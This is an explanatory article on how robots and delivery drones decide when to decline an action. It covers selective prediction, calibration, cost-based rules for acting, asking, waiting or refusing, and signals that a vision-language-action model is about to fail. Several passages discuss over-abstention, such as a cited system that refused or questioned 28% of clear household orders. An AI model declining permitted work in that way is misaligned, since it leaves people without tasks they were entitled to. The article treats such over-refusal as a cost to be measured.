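# Teaching robots and drones when to decline to act, when declining has a cost

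## What does it mean for a robot to decline, and why does declining cost something?

In robotics, abstention means withholding an action or an answer. The robot may stop, wait, look again, ask a person, hand over control or give up the task. The theory began with classifiers that may reject a case instead of labelling it, an idea that Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces to C. K. Chow in 1957. Robots have come to need abstention more recently, because people now give them orders in ordinary language and expect them to work in places nobody has prepared.

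Two kinds of model handle much of the process of turning an order into movement. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and returns text. In a robot, it usually serves as the planner, turning "clear the table" into a list of steps. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and returns motor commands. Either model will return some output for almost any input, so a robot declines only if its designers or training have given it a way to.

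*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention for robots as not executing an instruction that is ill-posed, ambiguous or physically infeasible, or that refers to something absent from the scene. This definition covers only faults in the instruction. In the broad sense, abstention also includes cases where the instruction is sound but the robot has an equally good reason to hold back, such as when fog obscures a drone's camera.

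Faulty requests are common. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, showed 50 people videos filmed in homes and other rooms and had them write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked context the robot would need to answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and a robot that has never been in the bathroom says it is dry. The participants wrote about recorded video and did not live with a robot, so the share in a real home could differ.

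### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

The simplest way for a system to abstain is selective prediction, in which it gives each output a confidence score and acts only when the score reaches a threshold. A separate model can produce the score. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that this lets the method work on a proprietary model that outsiders cannot retrain.

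Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts. Selective risk is the error rate, or the average loss, on those cases alone. In the notation of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a predictor f supplies the answer and a selector g returns 1 for "answer" and 0 for "abstain". Coverage is P(g(x) = 1), and selective risk is E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], where ℓ is the loss from giving the answer f(x) when the correct answer is y.

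An invented example shows how the two change together. A household robot must clear ten objects from a table by putting each one in the bin or on a shelf.

| Object | Confidence | Would its choice be right? | Threshold 50% | Threshold 70% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp packet | 98% | yes | acts | acts | acts |
| Hardback book | 95% | yes | acts | acts | acts |
| Banana skin | 93% | yes | acts | acts | acts |
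| Spectacles | 88% | yes | acts | acts | declines |
| Child's drawing on scrap paper | 84% | no | acts | acts | declines |
| Empty bottle | 79% | yes | acts | acts | declines |
| Phone charger | 72% | yes | acts | acts | declines |
| Ticket for next week | 64% | no | acts | declines | declines |
| Half-used candle | 58% | yes | acts | declines | declines |
| Loose screw | 51% | no | acts | declines | declines |
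| **Coverage** | | | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| **Selective risk** | | | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% prevents three mistakes, but it also leaves four objects on the table that the robot would have put in the right place. Over-abstention is declining when acting was right. Selective risk doesn't measure it, so a robot that cleared away only the crisp packet would have a perfect score. Under-abstention is acting when declining was right, as the robot does with the child's drawing at a threshold of 70%.

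A higher threshold does not always lower selective risk. At 80%, the robot in the example would act on five objects and get one wrong, a risk of 20%, which is worse than at 70%. The drawing scores higher than the bottle and the charger, so the stricter threshold removes two correct decisions and keeps the wrong one. How well selective prediction works depends on how well the scores rank correct decisions above wrong ones.

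Calibration is a different property: a system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition for a robot as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the task succeeds. For example, a calibrated robot completes 80% of the attempts it rates at 80%. The robot in the table has an average confidence of 78% and is right on 70% of the objects, which hints at overconfidence, though ten objects are far too few to tell.

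Scores can be well ordered but badly calibrated. If every score in the table dropped by 40 points, the order would stay the same, but a threshold of 70% would stop the robot from touching anything. Rabanser stresses that a correction that only stretches or shifts the scores cannot repair a bad ranking, because it preserves their order. A robot needs a good ranking to decline the right cases, and good calibration so that someone can read the threshold as a probability and weigh it against the consequences of a mistake.

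### Three reasons for being unsure

A single score doesn't show why the robot is unsure, and the right response depends on the reason. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes this objection. If the intent is unclear, the robot may need to ask a question. If it is unsure what an action will do, it may need to observe again, and if the plan is infeasible, it may need to use a different skill.

The instruction may be ambiguous, meaning it has two or more readings that call for different actions. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) give the example of telling a household robot to "Pick up the apple on the table" when the table holds several apples. Similarly, a drone might be told to leave a parcel at the back door of a house that has two. If both doors open onto the same step, the drone doesn't need to ask which one was meant.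 Otherwise, only the customer knows, and the drone can't find out with its camera. Sun and colleagues complain that roboticists use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, and they reserve "ambiguity" for language. A broader usage, which also applies the word to evidence, suits a drone whose camera shows a shape that could be a person or a coat.

A robot can receive a clear instruction and still face an unclear or unfamiliar scene. A home robot may have to fetch a particular medicine when the labels face the wall. A drone may have low sun in its camera, or be flying over a flooded garden unlike anything in its training data. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, tested what helps by running four methods on a robot arm with a mounted camera, in each of nine tabletop scenes. One method chose an object immediately, two asked questions based on the first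 camera view, and one could move the camera before it asked or chose.

When the right object was in view but an identifying detail was hidden, moving the camera and asking a person both worked, but asking took up the person's time with something the robot could have found out by moving the camera. When the object was outside the first view, moving the camera worked but asking failed, because a robot with a fixed camera could only offer the person the objects it already saw. The experiment ran only one trial per method in each scene, so it provides little evidence about success rates, but it does show how each method can succeed or fail.

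A robot may also be unable to do the task. Yeke and colleagues give the example "Put the keyboard inside the cup", and a drone may face gusts too strong for its motors. Asking what the person meant or getting a better view won't make the task possible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes this case from an ambiguous instruction. It samples several candidate motions, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model match the outcomes to the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra choice. A method called conformal prediction then uses past cases to build a shortlist that contains the right choice with a chosen probability. If the shortlist holds more than one option, the robot asks what the person meant. If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction.

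Refusing an unsafe order is different from declining out of uncertainty. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sorts instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. A robot can be quite certain that an order is unsafe, in which case it refuses because of a rule, and more information would not help.

In practice, a single instruction can give a robot more than one reason to decline. "Deliver this glass to another room", another example from Sun and colleagues, doesn't specify which room and also sends the robot through a space where people move unpredictably. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* warns that if the robot has matched a phrase to the wrong object, the error can spread to the task description, the movement and the robot's record of the scene. Agreement among the three then doesn't show that the robot has the right object.

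### What each form of declining uses up

The cost of abstention is the time, energy, bandwidth and human attention used up by not acting now, plus the missed task and any danger in standing still. Which of these costs a robot incurs depends on how it declines.

Stopping takes time and distance, and a stopped robot occupies whatever space it is in. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, that a robot may be inside its permitted area and still be moving too fast to stop before the edge. Waiting uses time and power, and it helps only if the scene is likely to become clearer. While the robot waits, its information gets older, so a grasp that was safe when the camera took its picture can be unsafe once a hand has entered the workspace.

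Looking again takes movement and computation, and a robot looking for the wrong thing can use a lot of both. Wu and colleagues describe a robot that wandered around a house because the user had not said which pillow to check.

Asking a question takes up a person's attention, plus radio bandwidth if the person is elsewhere. In remote assistance, a distant person answers the robot's question or suggests a course while the robot keeps control of its motion. Bad questions are more of a burden than good ones. In one of Liu and Yang's trials, the robot repeated its question about what the package looked like after the user had already named the medicine. Asking can also be risky. Derner penalizes asking about an unsafe order because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out.

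Handing over control demands much more of the person, who has to understand the situation and then drive the machine or correct its movements. Yuan and colleagues treat a spoken question as a small burden and this kind of intervention as a large one, so they designed their system to reduce interventions. If the robot gives up, the task goes undone and the time and energy already spent on it are wasted. People may also like the robot less. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. Derner assigns a loss of 1 to a needless question and 4 to refusing a clear instruction. These figures are an operator's preferences, not measurements, but the order is plausible for most household work.

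Engineers use the word "fallback" for what a machine does when it declines to act. A robot can try several fallbacks in order, as in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026). When no available action passes the safety check, the robot brakes. If braking is not enough, it backs up to the last position from which it had an acceptable move, then plans again with more candidate actions, and finally calls for a human operator. The paper treats the frequency of fallbacks as a result to report alongside the collision rate, because a robot that stays safe by stopping all the time is useless.

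### Why a machine with a body cannot simply do nothing

A robot that declines to act still takes up space and is usually still doing something. A multirotor drone has to run its motors to hover, which drains the battery it needs for the flight home. A driverless car that stops in its lane delays everyone behind it, who may include an ambulance crew. By comparison, when a chatbot replies "I don't know", the user loses a little time and can ask someone else.

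The problem is clearest in walking robots. The emergency stop on an ordinary factory machine brings it to rest by cutting the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that a humanoid without power falls, which is a hazard. Its safe state is a balanced stand, which its control software must continuously maintain, so the robot can fail even at doing nothing. The Siemens researchers put a small commercial humanoid in a work cell with a light curtain and an emergency stop. Established safety methods could account for everything up to the moment the stop command left the safety controller, but they could not certify what the robot did next.

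That result bears on the ladder of fallbacks, whose first step assumes that a verified braking manoeuvre exists for every state in which the robot operates. This assumption is reasonable for a slow machine on wheels but may be false for a humanoid with one foot in the air. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats the safety of an emergency stop as dependent on the robot's state when the stop begins. Such a robot has to judge whether it can decline safely before it declines, and the chance to decline safely may pass.

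### A drone above a landing pad

Declining has all of these costs for delivery drones, which are becoming more common. Amazon plans to serve nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026, six times its current coverage, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), an article on the company's news site.

Suppose a drone arrives with a parcel and its camera shows a dark shape on the landing pad, which may be a person crouching or a coat that has slipped off a chair. The order is clear and the drone is able to land, so the only doubt is about what the shape is. The drone can descend anyway. It can hover to see whether the shape moves, since a person may move but a coat won't unless there is wind. It can also fly sideways for a different angle, or send the picture to a remote assistant, who sees the same poor image and may be no surer.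 Hovering, changing angle and waiting for the assistant all use battery before the doubt is resolved, which leaves less for the other options. The drone can also fly home with the parcel. That avoids hurting anyone on the pad, but the customer goes without the delivery even if the shape was a coat, and a second attempt means another flight over the same streets.

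## When is declining the better choice?

Declining is the better choice when it has a lower expected loss than acting. Expected loss is the average loss across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so an action with a 10% chance of doing 50 units of damage has an expected loss of 5. To compare its options, a robot needs a probability for each possible situation and the loss from each action in that situation.

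### Chow's rule

The simplest way to compare acting with declining goes back to C. K. Chow. It assigns a loss of 0 to a correct choice, 1 to a wrong one and c to declining. If the most likely option has probability p, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and no other choice has a lower one. Declining always has a loss of c. Acting is therefore worthwhile only when 1 − p ≤ c, which gives Chow's rule of acting only if p ≥ 1 − c.

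Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, give the example of a program that diagnoses an illness only at 80% confidence or higher and otherwise recommends more tests. Under Chow's rule, that threshold implies that the extra tests are a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis.

The rule also gives a threshold for the household robot that sorts ten objects between the bin and the shelf. If leaving an object on the table is 0.3 times as bad as a mistake, the threshold is 70%. The robot then makes one mistake and abstains three times, which is as bad as 1.9 mistakes. A threshold of 50% leads to three mistakes, and a threshold of 90% leads to no mistakes but seven abstentions, which are as bad as 2.1 mistakes. The 90% threshold would have been best by selective risk alone.

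With K options, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/K, so choosing it has an expected cost of at most 1 − 1/K. If the fallback is bad enough that c reaches that level, a robot following the rule never abstains, even when it has no idea which option is right. The limit is 0.5 for two options and 0.9 for ten. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) proves the two-option case by replacing every abstention with a coin flip and showing that the loss does not rise.

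Abstaining can still help when its penalty is only slightly smaller than the expected loss from a guess. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) studies a program that receives yes-or-no advice from several experts in each round and then answers or abstains. The program's regret is its expected loss beyond that of the best single expert. Without abstention, the best possible guarantee on regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.49, just under the 0.5 expected from a random guess, regret with ten experts is guaranteed to stay below about 58 however long the program runs. However, the program receives the right answer even after it abstains, while a drone that flies home gets no feedback on whether the shape on the pad was a person.

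A robot applying the rule only needs to determine whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A badly calibrated score can still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. In one system examined in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), the raw scores led to more abstentions than the calibrated ones for most values of c, and these extra abstentions were unnecessary.

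### Unequal mistakes and several ways to decline

Some mistakes cost more than others, and a robot usually has more than one way to decline. The same comparison handles both complications. For each action a, the robot multiplies the cost in each state s by the probability of that state and adds up the results:

R(a) = Σ P(s) × cost(a, s)

The robot then takes the action with the lowest total cost. Asking, waiting and refusing also count as actions, each with its own cost. These costs can vary from case to case, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of abstaining as c(x), where x is the input. A robot needs a cost that varies because stopping on a level crossing is far more dangerous than stopping in a car park.

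Derner applies the method to spoken or written orders, with these costs:

| Action | Clear order | Ambiguous order | Infeasible order | Unsafe order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an order is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing it, p + 2(1 − p) for asking and 4p for refusing. The robot should therefore execute the order when p is above 18/19, or about 95%, refuse when p is below 40%, and ask in between. If the order is instead either clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it when p is above 5/6, or about 83%, and ask otherwise. Refusing is never best there, because asking has a lower loss whether the order is clear or ambiguous.

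A robot that is 90% sure an order is clear should carry it out if the remaining 10% is the chance that the order is ambiguous, but should ask first if it is the chance that the order is dangerous. A single confidence threshold can't produce both decisions, because the robot's confidence is 90% in both cases.

Keeping the costs separate from the probabilities also lets an operator change the costs without retraining anything. If executing an unsafe order costs 100 instead of 20, the threshold for executing rises to about 99% while the threshold for refusing stays at 40%, so the robot asks more questions but doesn't refuse more orders.

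Derner tested a prompt that gave a language model the cost table and let it choose against a system that estimated the probabilities separately and then applied the formula. On household orders, the average loss was 0.57 with the prompt and 0.28 with the formula. In two tests on other kinds of order, the formula's loss was significantly lower for only two of the six model configurations. The comparison also favoured the formula, because Derner had fitted its probability estimates to 432 labelled orders and used eleven model calls per decision instead of one. The formula system declined some orders it should have carried out, executing 72% of the clear household orders, compared with 92% for a prompt that simply asked what to do. Derner tested only decisions about text, without a physical robot.

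### The drone and the landing pad

The formula can show what the delivery drone should do about the dark shape on the landing pad. Suppose the pad is clear with probability 0.85. Landing has a cost of 0 if the pad is clear and 100 if it is occupied, while flying home has a cost of 8 either way. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying every cost by ten wouldn't change the decision.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that a drone's landing pad is not clear. If landing on an obstructed pad carries a loss of 100 and flying home carries a loss of 8, the expected loss from landing is 0.15 × 100 = 15. Flying home is therefore better, even though the pad is probably clear. The drone should land only if the probability of a clear pad is above 1 − 8/100, or 92%.

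Now suppose the drone can take a second look, with a penalty of 2 for the time and battery it uses. The sensor is right 90% of the time, whether or not the pad is clear.

- The sensor reports a clear pad with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. The chance that the pad is occupied then drops to 0.015/0.78, or 1.9%. Landing now costs about 1.9, so the drone lands.
- The sensor reports an occupied pad with probability 0.22. The chance that the pad is occupied rises to 0.135/0.22, or 61%, and the drone flies home at a cost of 8.

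The expected cost of looking first is 2 + 0.78 × 1.9 + 0.22 × 8, or about 5.2. This is lower than the expected cost of either landing at once or flying home at once.

With a low battery, the drone can't reach home. Its only fallback is to ditch, coming down somewhere else and probably losing the drone and the parcel, at a cost of 30. A second look now costs 12 because it uses energy the drone needs for a controlled descent. The drone would ditch after a report of an occupied pad, so looking first costs 12 + 0.78 × 1.9 + 0.22 × 30, or about 20.

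| | Full battery | Low battery |
|---|---|---|
| Land now | 15 | **15** |
| Look first | **5.3** | 20.1 |
| Decline now | 8 (fly home) | 30 (ditch) |

The drone has the same belief about the pad in both columns, but it should look in the first and land in the second. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore lead to the wrong action in at least one column.

### What a second look is worth

Looking is more useful on a low battery than on a full one because the drone's other options are worse. Leaving aside the cost of the look itself, looking reduces the expected cost by 4.7 on a full battery (from 8 to 3.3) and by 6.9 on a low battery (from 15 to 8.1). The drone should skip the look on a low battery only because the cost of looking rises from 2 to 12.

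This saving is the value of information, and a robot should gather information when its value exceeds its cost. Derner applies the same test to questions: asking is best when the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the decision that follows is lower than the cost of the best immediate action. As the cost of asking rises, a robot should rely on less reliable judgements of its own. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate that if a question's cost increases sixfold, the accuracy below which the robot should ask falls from 82% to 24%.

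Information has value only if it could change what the robot does. In *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026), a robot handles parts whose physical properties it can't see, such as a control that clicks into place at unknown positions. Before committing to an action, it can run a short experiment, such as sweeping the part towards its stop. It does so only if experimenting first is better than committing immediately, given the time the experiment takes and the risk of breaking a constraint. The robot assigns no value to measuring a part's inertia when no instruction depends on that inertia.

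Many designers use a simpler test, which compares the robot's overall uncertainty with the burden of interrupting someone. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) measures its uncertainty about a person's goal by entropy, which is highest when all the possible goals are equally likely. Entropy doesn't measure whether confusing two goals would do harm. A drone choosing between two back doors that open onto the same step could have maximum entropy and still gain nothing from asking which door to use.

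A robot can also learn from acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the benefit of a user's correction after a wrong action, which lets the assistant try again. If a robot can easily take back the wrong mug, fetching one may be better than asking which mug the user wants. This reasoning doesn't support acting when a drone is above what may be a person, because nobody can undo a mistake there.

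### When to stop looking

A robot can look more than once before acting. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) describes a robot that has found a mug and could deliver it, ask whether there are others, or keep searching the room. If it searches too long, it only collects redundant information. *Time-varying decision boundaries* separates the decision problem, which is what to choose, from the stopping problem, which is how much evidence to gather first.

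In optimal stopping theory, the robot compares two quantities at each step: the expected loss from its best immediate action, and the loss from making one more observation plus the expected loss from continuing in the best way afterward. When there are only two possibilities, such as a clear or an occupied pad, the solution is usually a band of probabilities. The robot keeps looking while its estimate is inside the band and commits to a choice once the estimate is outside it. In the classic version, which Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s, the band stays the same over time.

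A drone with a full battery and one look available should look before deciding if its confidence is between 68% and 97%. Below that range it should fly home at once, and above it, land at once. At 85%, it should look, and the report will either raise its confidence to 98%, so it should land, or lower it to 39%, so it should fly home. If the drone could look repeatedly, one look would still be enough with a penalty of 2 per look, but with a penalty of 0.5, another look would be worthwhile after either report.

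This calculation assumes that errors in different pictures are independent. If low sun caused the error in the first picture, a second picture from the same angle will probably repeat it, and treating the two as independent would make the drone's confidence estimate too high.

The cost of an observation may also be unknown in advance, as when a drone asks a remote assistant a question and doesn't know how long the answer will take. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, study decision-makers who can abandon an observation partway through. They find that setting a limit at which to abandon an observation doesn't reduce the expected total cost if the observation's cost becomes known only after the result arrives. That finding doesn't apply to the drone, which can track the cost as it hovers and give up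 before the answer arrives.

### Deadlines and shrinking reserves

Wald's fixed band suits a robot that can wait indefinitely, with the same penalty for each unit of time. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, add a deadline that arrives at a random time. Their decision-maker receives a stream of evidence for one of two hypotheses and incurs a small penalty for each unit of time, a penalty of 1 for a wrong choice and a penalty of d for missing the deadline. Waiting therefore adds to the time penalty and also brings the deadline closer. Frazier and Yu prove that the band narrows over time and eventually closes, so the decision-maker should accept weaker evidence the longer it has waited.

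The proof requires d to be at least 0.5, so that missing the deadline is never better than a blind guess. If the penalty for missing it is small, the band may widen instead, because the best plan can be to let time run out. This applies to a cleaning robot near the end of its shift if it can leave an unidentified object for someone else, but not to the drone, which will crash if it runs out of time.

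The penalty for each second of delay matters separately from the deadline. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) analyses statistical tests that earn the same reward whenever they reach a conclusion before a deadline. In one standard case, the best such test never reaches a conclusion early. Similarly, if a designer sets a latest landing time for a drone but no penalty for hovering, the drone may hover until the last moment.

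In *Under Pressure*, Camboni and Durandard (2024) prove a more general result: the band shrinks when the decision-maker's prospects worsen with time and grows when they improve. If evidence arrives at an increasing rate, waiting for more of it is worthwhile. An inspection robot therefore has a reason to wait at dawn, when the light is improving, that it lacks at dusk. People adjust in roughly the same way. In the experiments in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, participants required less evidence as a trial went on, and this requirement fell faster when the cost of deliberation was higher.

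For a drone, the remaining battery reserve is a better guide than the clock, because a headwind can drain the same battery in half the time. The important threshold is the reserve needed to fly home. At 85% confidence, the best plan has a cost of 5.3 while the drone can still reach home. Just after it no longer can, the best plan has a cost of 15 on the figures above. Hovering past that point therefore adds nearly 10 units to the cost, on top of the energy used. On a low battery, the band also shifts to 56% to 77%, so the drone should land at a lower confidence than before. It should also be slower to give up, because ditching is much worse than flying home.

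### The dispute over setting costs

All of these results depend on the costs, and nobody measured the 100, the 30 or the 8. In *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, Balsubramani (2016) warns that there may be no clear way to choose c. One alternative is to limit how often the system may abstain and minimize errors within that limit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) similarly uses two limits on the rejection rate instead of the unknown costs.

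However, Balsubramani also proves that limiting abstention and penalizing it lead to the same set of best trade-offs. Anyone who sets a limit is therefore also setting a penalty, perhaps without knowing how large it is. A fixed limit is also awkward for robots, since a drone may have good reason to decline half its deliveries on a foggy day. If it reaches the limit by noon, it has to guess for the rest of the day.

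A more useful reply is to work out how wrong the costs would have to be to change the decision. On a full battery, looking first is best if the cost of landing on an occupied pad is between 28 and 283, so two operators whose estimates differ by a factor of ten could still agree on what to do. On a low battery, the drone should land if that cost is below 138, look first if it is between 138 and 760, and ditch if it is above 760. The assumed cost of 100 is close to 138, so a modest error could change the advice to land.

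The same idea works for whole systems. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes curves that show a model's accuracy at every rejection rate, or at a range of rejection costs if nobody can set the rate directly. Designers who build the rejection cost, c, into training may have to retrain the model for each point on the curve. Testing a range of costs shows which disagreements about the cost matter, but people still have to settle those disagreements.

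Some people object that deaths and delays have no common scale. The drone example supports this objection well. If the penalty is 8 for flying home and 100 for landing on a person, then landing on a person counts as no worse than abandoning 12.5 deliveries. Few people would defend a penalty of 100 after seeing this comparison.

A hard constraint appears to avoid the exchange rate. The operator could forbid landing whenever the chance of an occupied pad is above 2%, and let the drone minimize cost among the remaining actions. The low-battery drone would then have to look before landing, and could land if the sensor reported a clear pad, because that report lowers the chance of an occupied pad to 1.9%. With a limit of 1%, it could not land even after a clear report, so looking would not help and it should ditch immediately.

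A constraint of this kind still implies a cost for landing on an occupied pad. Declining to land at a risk of 2% is justified on cost only if that figure is at least 400 when the alternative is flying home, and at least 1,500 when the alternative is ditching. The same limit therefore implies a value for the person on the pad that is almost four times as high when the battery is low, although nobody chose that difference. A constraint can also rule out every option, because a ditching drone may hit someone too. The operator then has to rank the forbidden actions, which is the comparison the constraint was meant to avoid.

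Derner tried combining the cost formula with a hard limit on the risk of executing an unsafe order. The average loss in validation was 0.252 with the limit and 0.251 without it. The limit probably made little difference because a cost of 20 already stops the robot from executing an order unless the chance of danger is small.

Another objection is that averages hide rare disasters. Over 1,000 encounters like the one on a full battery, the pad would be occupied 150 times, and the second look would miss 15 of those, so the plan with an expected cost of 5.3 includes 15 landings on an occupied pad. Flying home every time would cause none, at a total cost of 8,000 instead of about 5,300. If an operator is appalled by this trade, then 100 was much too low a cost to assign to landing on an occupied pad. Above 283, the formula also recommends flying home. Reporting the number of disasters next to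 the average makes it easier to notice when that cost has been set too low.

A stricter response is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Flying home can never cost more than 8, so the drone would fly home without delivering whenever its camera left any doubt that the pad was clear, even if it were 99.99% certain. Balsubramani uses a milder worst case, counting only answers consistent with the measured error rates of a set of predictors. Similarly, the drone could treat its 85% as anything from 75% to 90% and plan for 75%. On a low battery, looking would then cost 23.5 and landing 25, so it would look first. Someone has to choose that range, though, and it protects people only if conditions on the day resemble those in the data it is based on.

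A stricter standard takes more tests to verify. Derner's system executed none of the 142 unsafe orders in its tests, but that result only shows, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 2.1%. An operator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a drone lands on an occupied pad less than once in 10,000 occasions.

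## How can a robot tell that it is unsure?

The landing pad example gave the drone an initial 85% chance that the pad was clear, without explaining where that figure came from. A real robot has to estimate it using the models that interpret its orders, process its camera images and control its movements. Engineers use four main signals: the probabilities a model assigns to its own outputs, disagreement among several outputs, the input's distance from familiar data, and patterns inside the model that tend to come before a failure. Each signal detects only some causes of uncertainty.

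### Probabilities and disagreement

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. When a robot's planner uses a language model to choose among written options, these probabilities can reveal an ambiguous instruction. For example, a model told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may split its probability between two bowls on the counter.

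Token probabilities are a poor guide to whether a movement will work. Some VLAs produce their motor commands as tokens, so *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLAs, tested whether improbable tokens were associated with failed tasks. On tasks held back from the detectors' training, the four token-based scores gave a failed run a higher warning score than a successful one 54% to 62% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Yuan and colleagues point out that there are several good ways to grasp a cup, so a model can spread probability across motions that would all succeed.

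A designer can also ask a model to state its confidence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran four language models as software agents for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Accurate confidence at each step also does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose a robot is correct 80% of the time on each of two steps. It gets both right 64% of the time if the errors are independent, 80% if they always occur in the same attempts, and 60% if they never do.

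A robot can easily measure disagreement by running the model several times on the same input and comparing the results. It can also compare successive predictions from a vision-language-action model, which usually predicts a short sequence of actions, carries out part of it and then predicts again. A large difference where the old and new sequences overlap suggests that the policy (the model that turns observations into actions) is unstable. Disagreement can come from an ambiguous instruction, an unfamiliar scene or a harmless choice between two good grasps, and its size doesn't show which.

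In *SAFE*'s tests, comparing overlapping sequences with ten samples at each step scored 85% on new tasks for one VLA, the best of any method, but 48% for another. Sampling also takes time a moving robot may not have. On one graphics card, drawing ten samples instead of one slowed the two VLAs by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

Several outputs can agree on a mistake. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) asked a planner the same question with 20 different prompts, and in some scenarios all 20 answers were wrong.

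### Distance and internal warning signs

A model turns each input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A robot can store the embeddings from earlier runs and measure how far a new one lies from them. This distance picks up unfamiliar scenes, such as a flooded garden below a drone, but tends to miss an ambiguous order in a familiar kitchen. It can also raise false alarms, since the robot may still be able to do an unfamiliar task. *SAFE* makes this objection to methods that treat every departure from past successes as a failure, because people buy general-purpose robots to do new things.

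The alternative is to train a small network to recognize failure from the internal state of the vision-language-action model (VLA). In one VLA, *SAFE* found that failing runs from different tasks moved into the same region of the embedding space. A detector trained on successful and failed runs of some tasks could therefore warn of failure on others, and it added less than a millisecond per step.

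The table gives *SAFE*'s average simulation scores for the version of each signal that did best on new tasks. The averages are only roughly comparable, because some methods do not work with every VLA.

| Signal | Mainly responds to | Tends to miss | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Ambiguous orders, in a planner choosing among written options | Confident mistakes | 56% | 62% |
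| Spread of ten sampled motions | An undecided policy | Mistakes that all samples share | 71% | 71% |
| Overlap of successive sequences, one sample | An unstable policy | Steady progress towards the wrong goal | 74% | 74% |
| Distance from earlier runs | Unfamiliar scenes | Ambiguous orders in familiar scenes | 81% | 74% |
| Trained failure detector | A task going wrong | Failures unlike those in training | 81% | 78% |

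### Warnings that arrive in time

These scores give a detector credit for noticing a failure at any point in the run, even after the cup has hit the floor. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts only warnings that come at or before the start of the failure. Its detector, VLA-TuG, is trained on the part of each failed run before the failure began, so it learns the signs that a failure is coming. A language model marked the start of each failure from video, for about one cent per failed run.

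The score is the average share of failures caught in time as the permitted rate of false alarms rises from 0 to 40%. Sounding the alarm on randomly chosen runs would score at most 20%. On simulated tasks that needed a skill absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39% and a detector from *SAFE* scored 30%. One distance measure fell from 71% on familiar tasks to 16% on these. When the new tasks used familiar skills, VLA-TuG and the *SAFE* detector both scored 40%. On new tasks with a real robot, they scored 26% and 25%, not much better than chance.

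A detector of this kind needs examples of failure, which can be expensive to collect on real hardware. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) trains only on successful runs. It uses a VLA's internal state to estimate how far the task has advanced, and gives a warning when progress departs from the usual course. It matched or beat *SAFE*, and ran 5 to 20,000 times faster than a separate large model watching the robot. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also needs no examples of failure. It combines distance from the training data with the overlap between successive action sequences.

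Other designs differ in what they predict. *FailureSpot* (2026) gives each moment a failure score and compares it with a threshold that changes during the task, since some stages look riskier than others even when nothing is wrong. *VLA-Scope* (2026) predicts how the whole run will end, partly from an estimate of how unfamiliar the first image and the instruction are.

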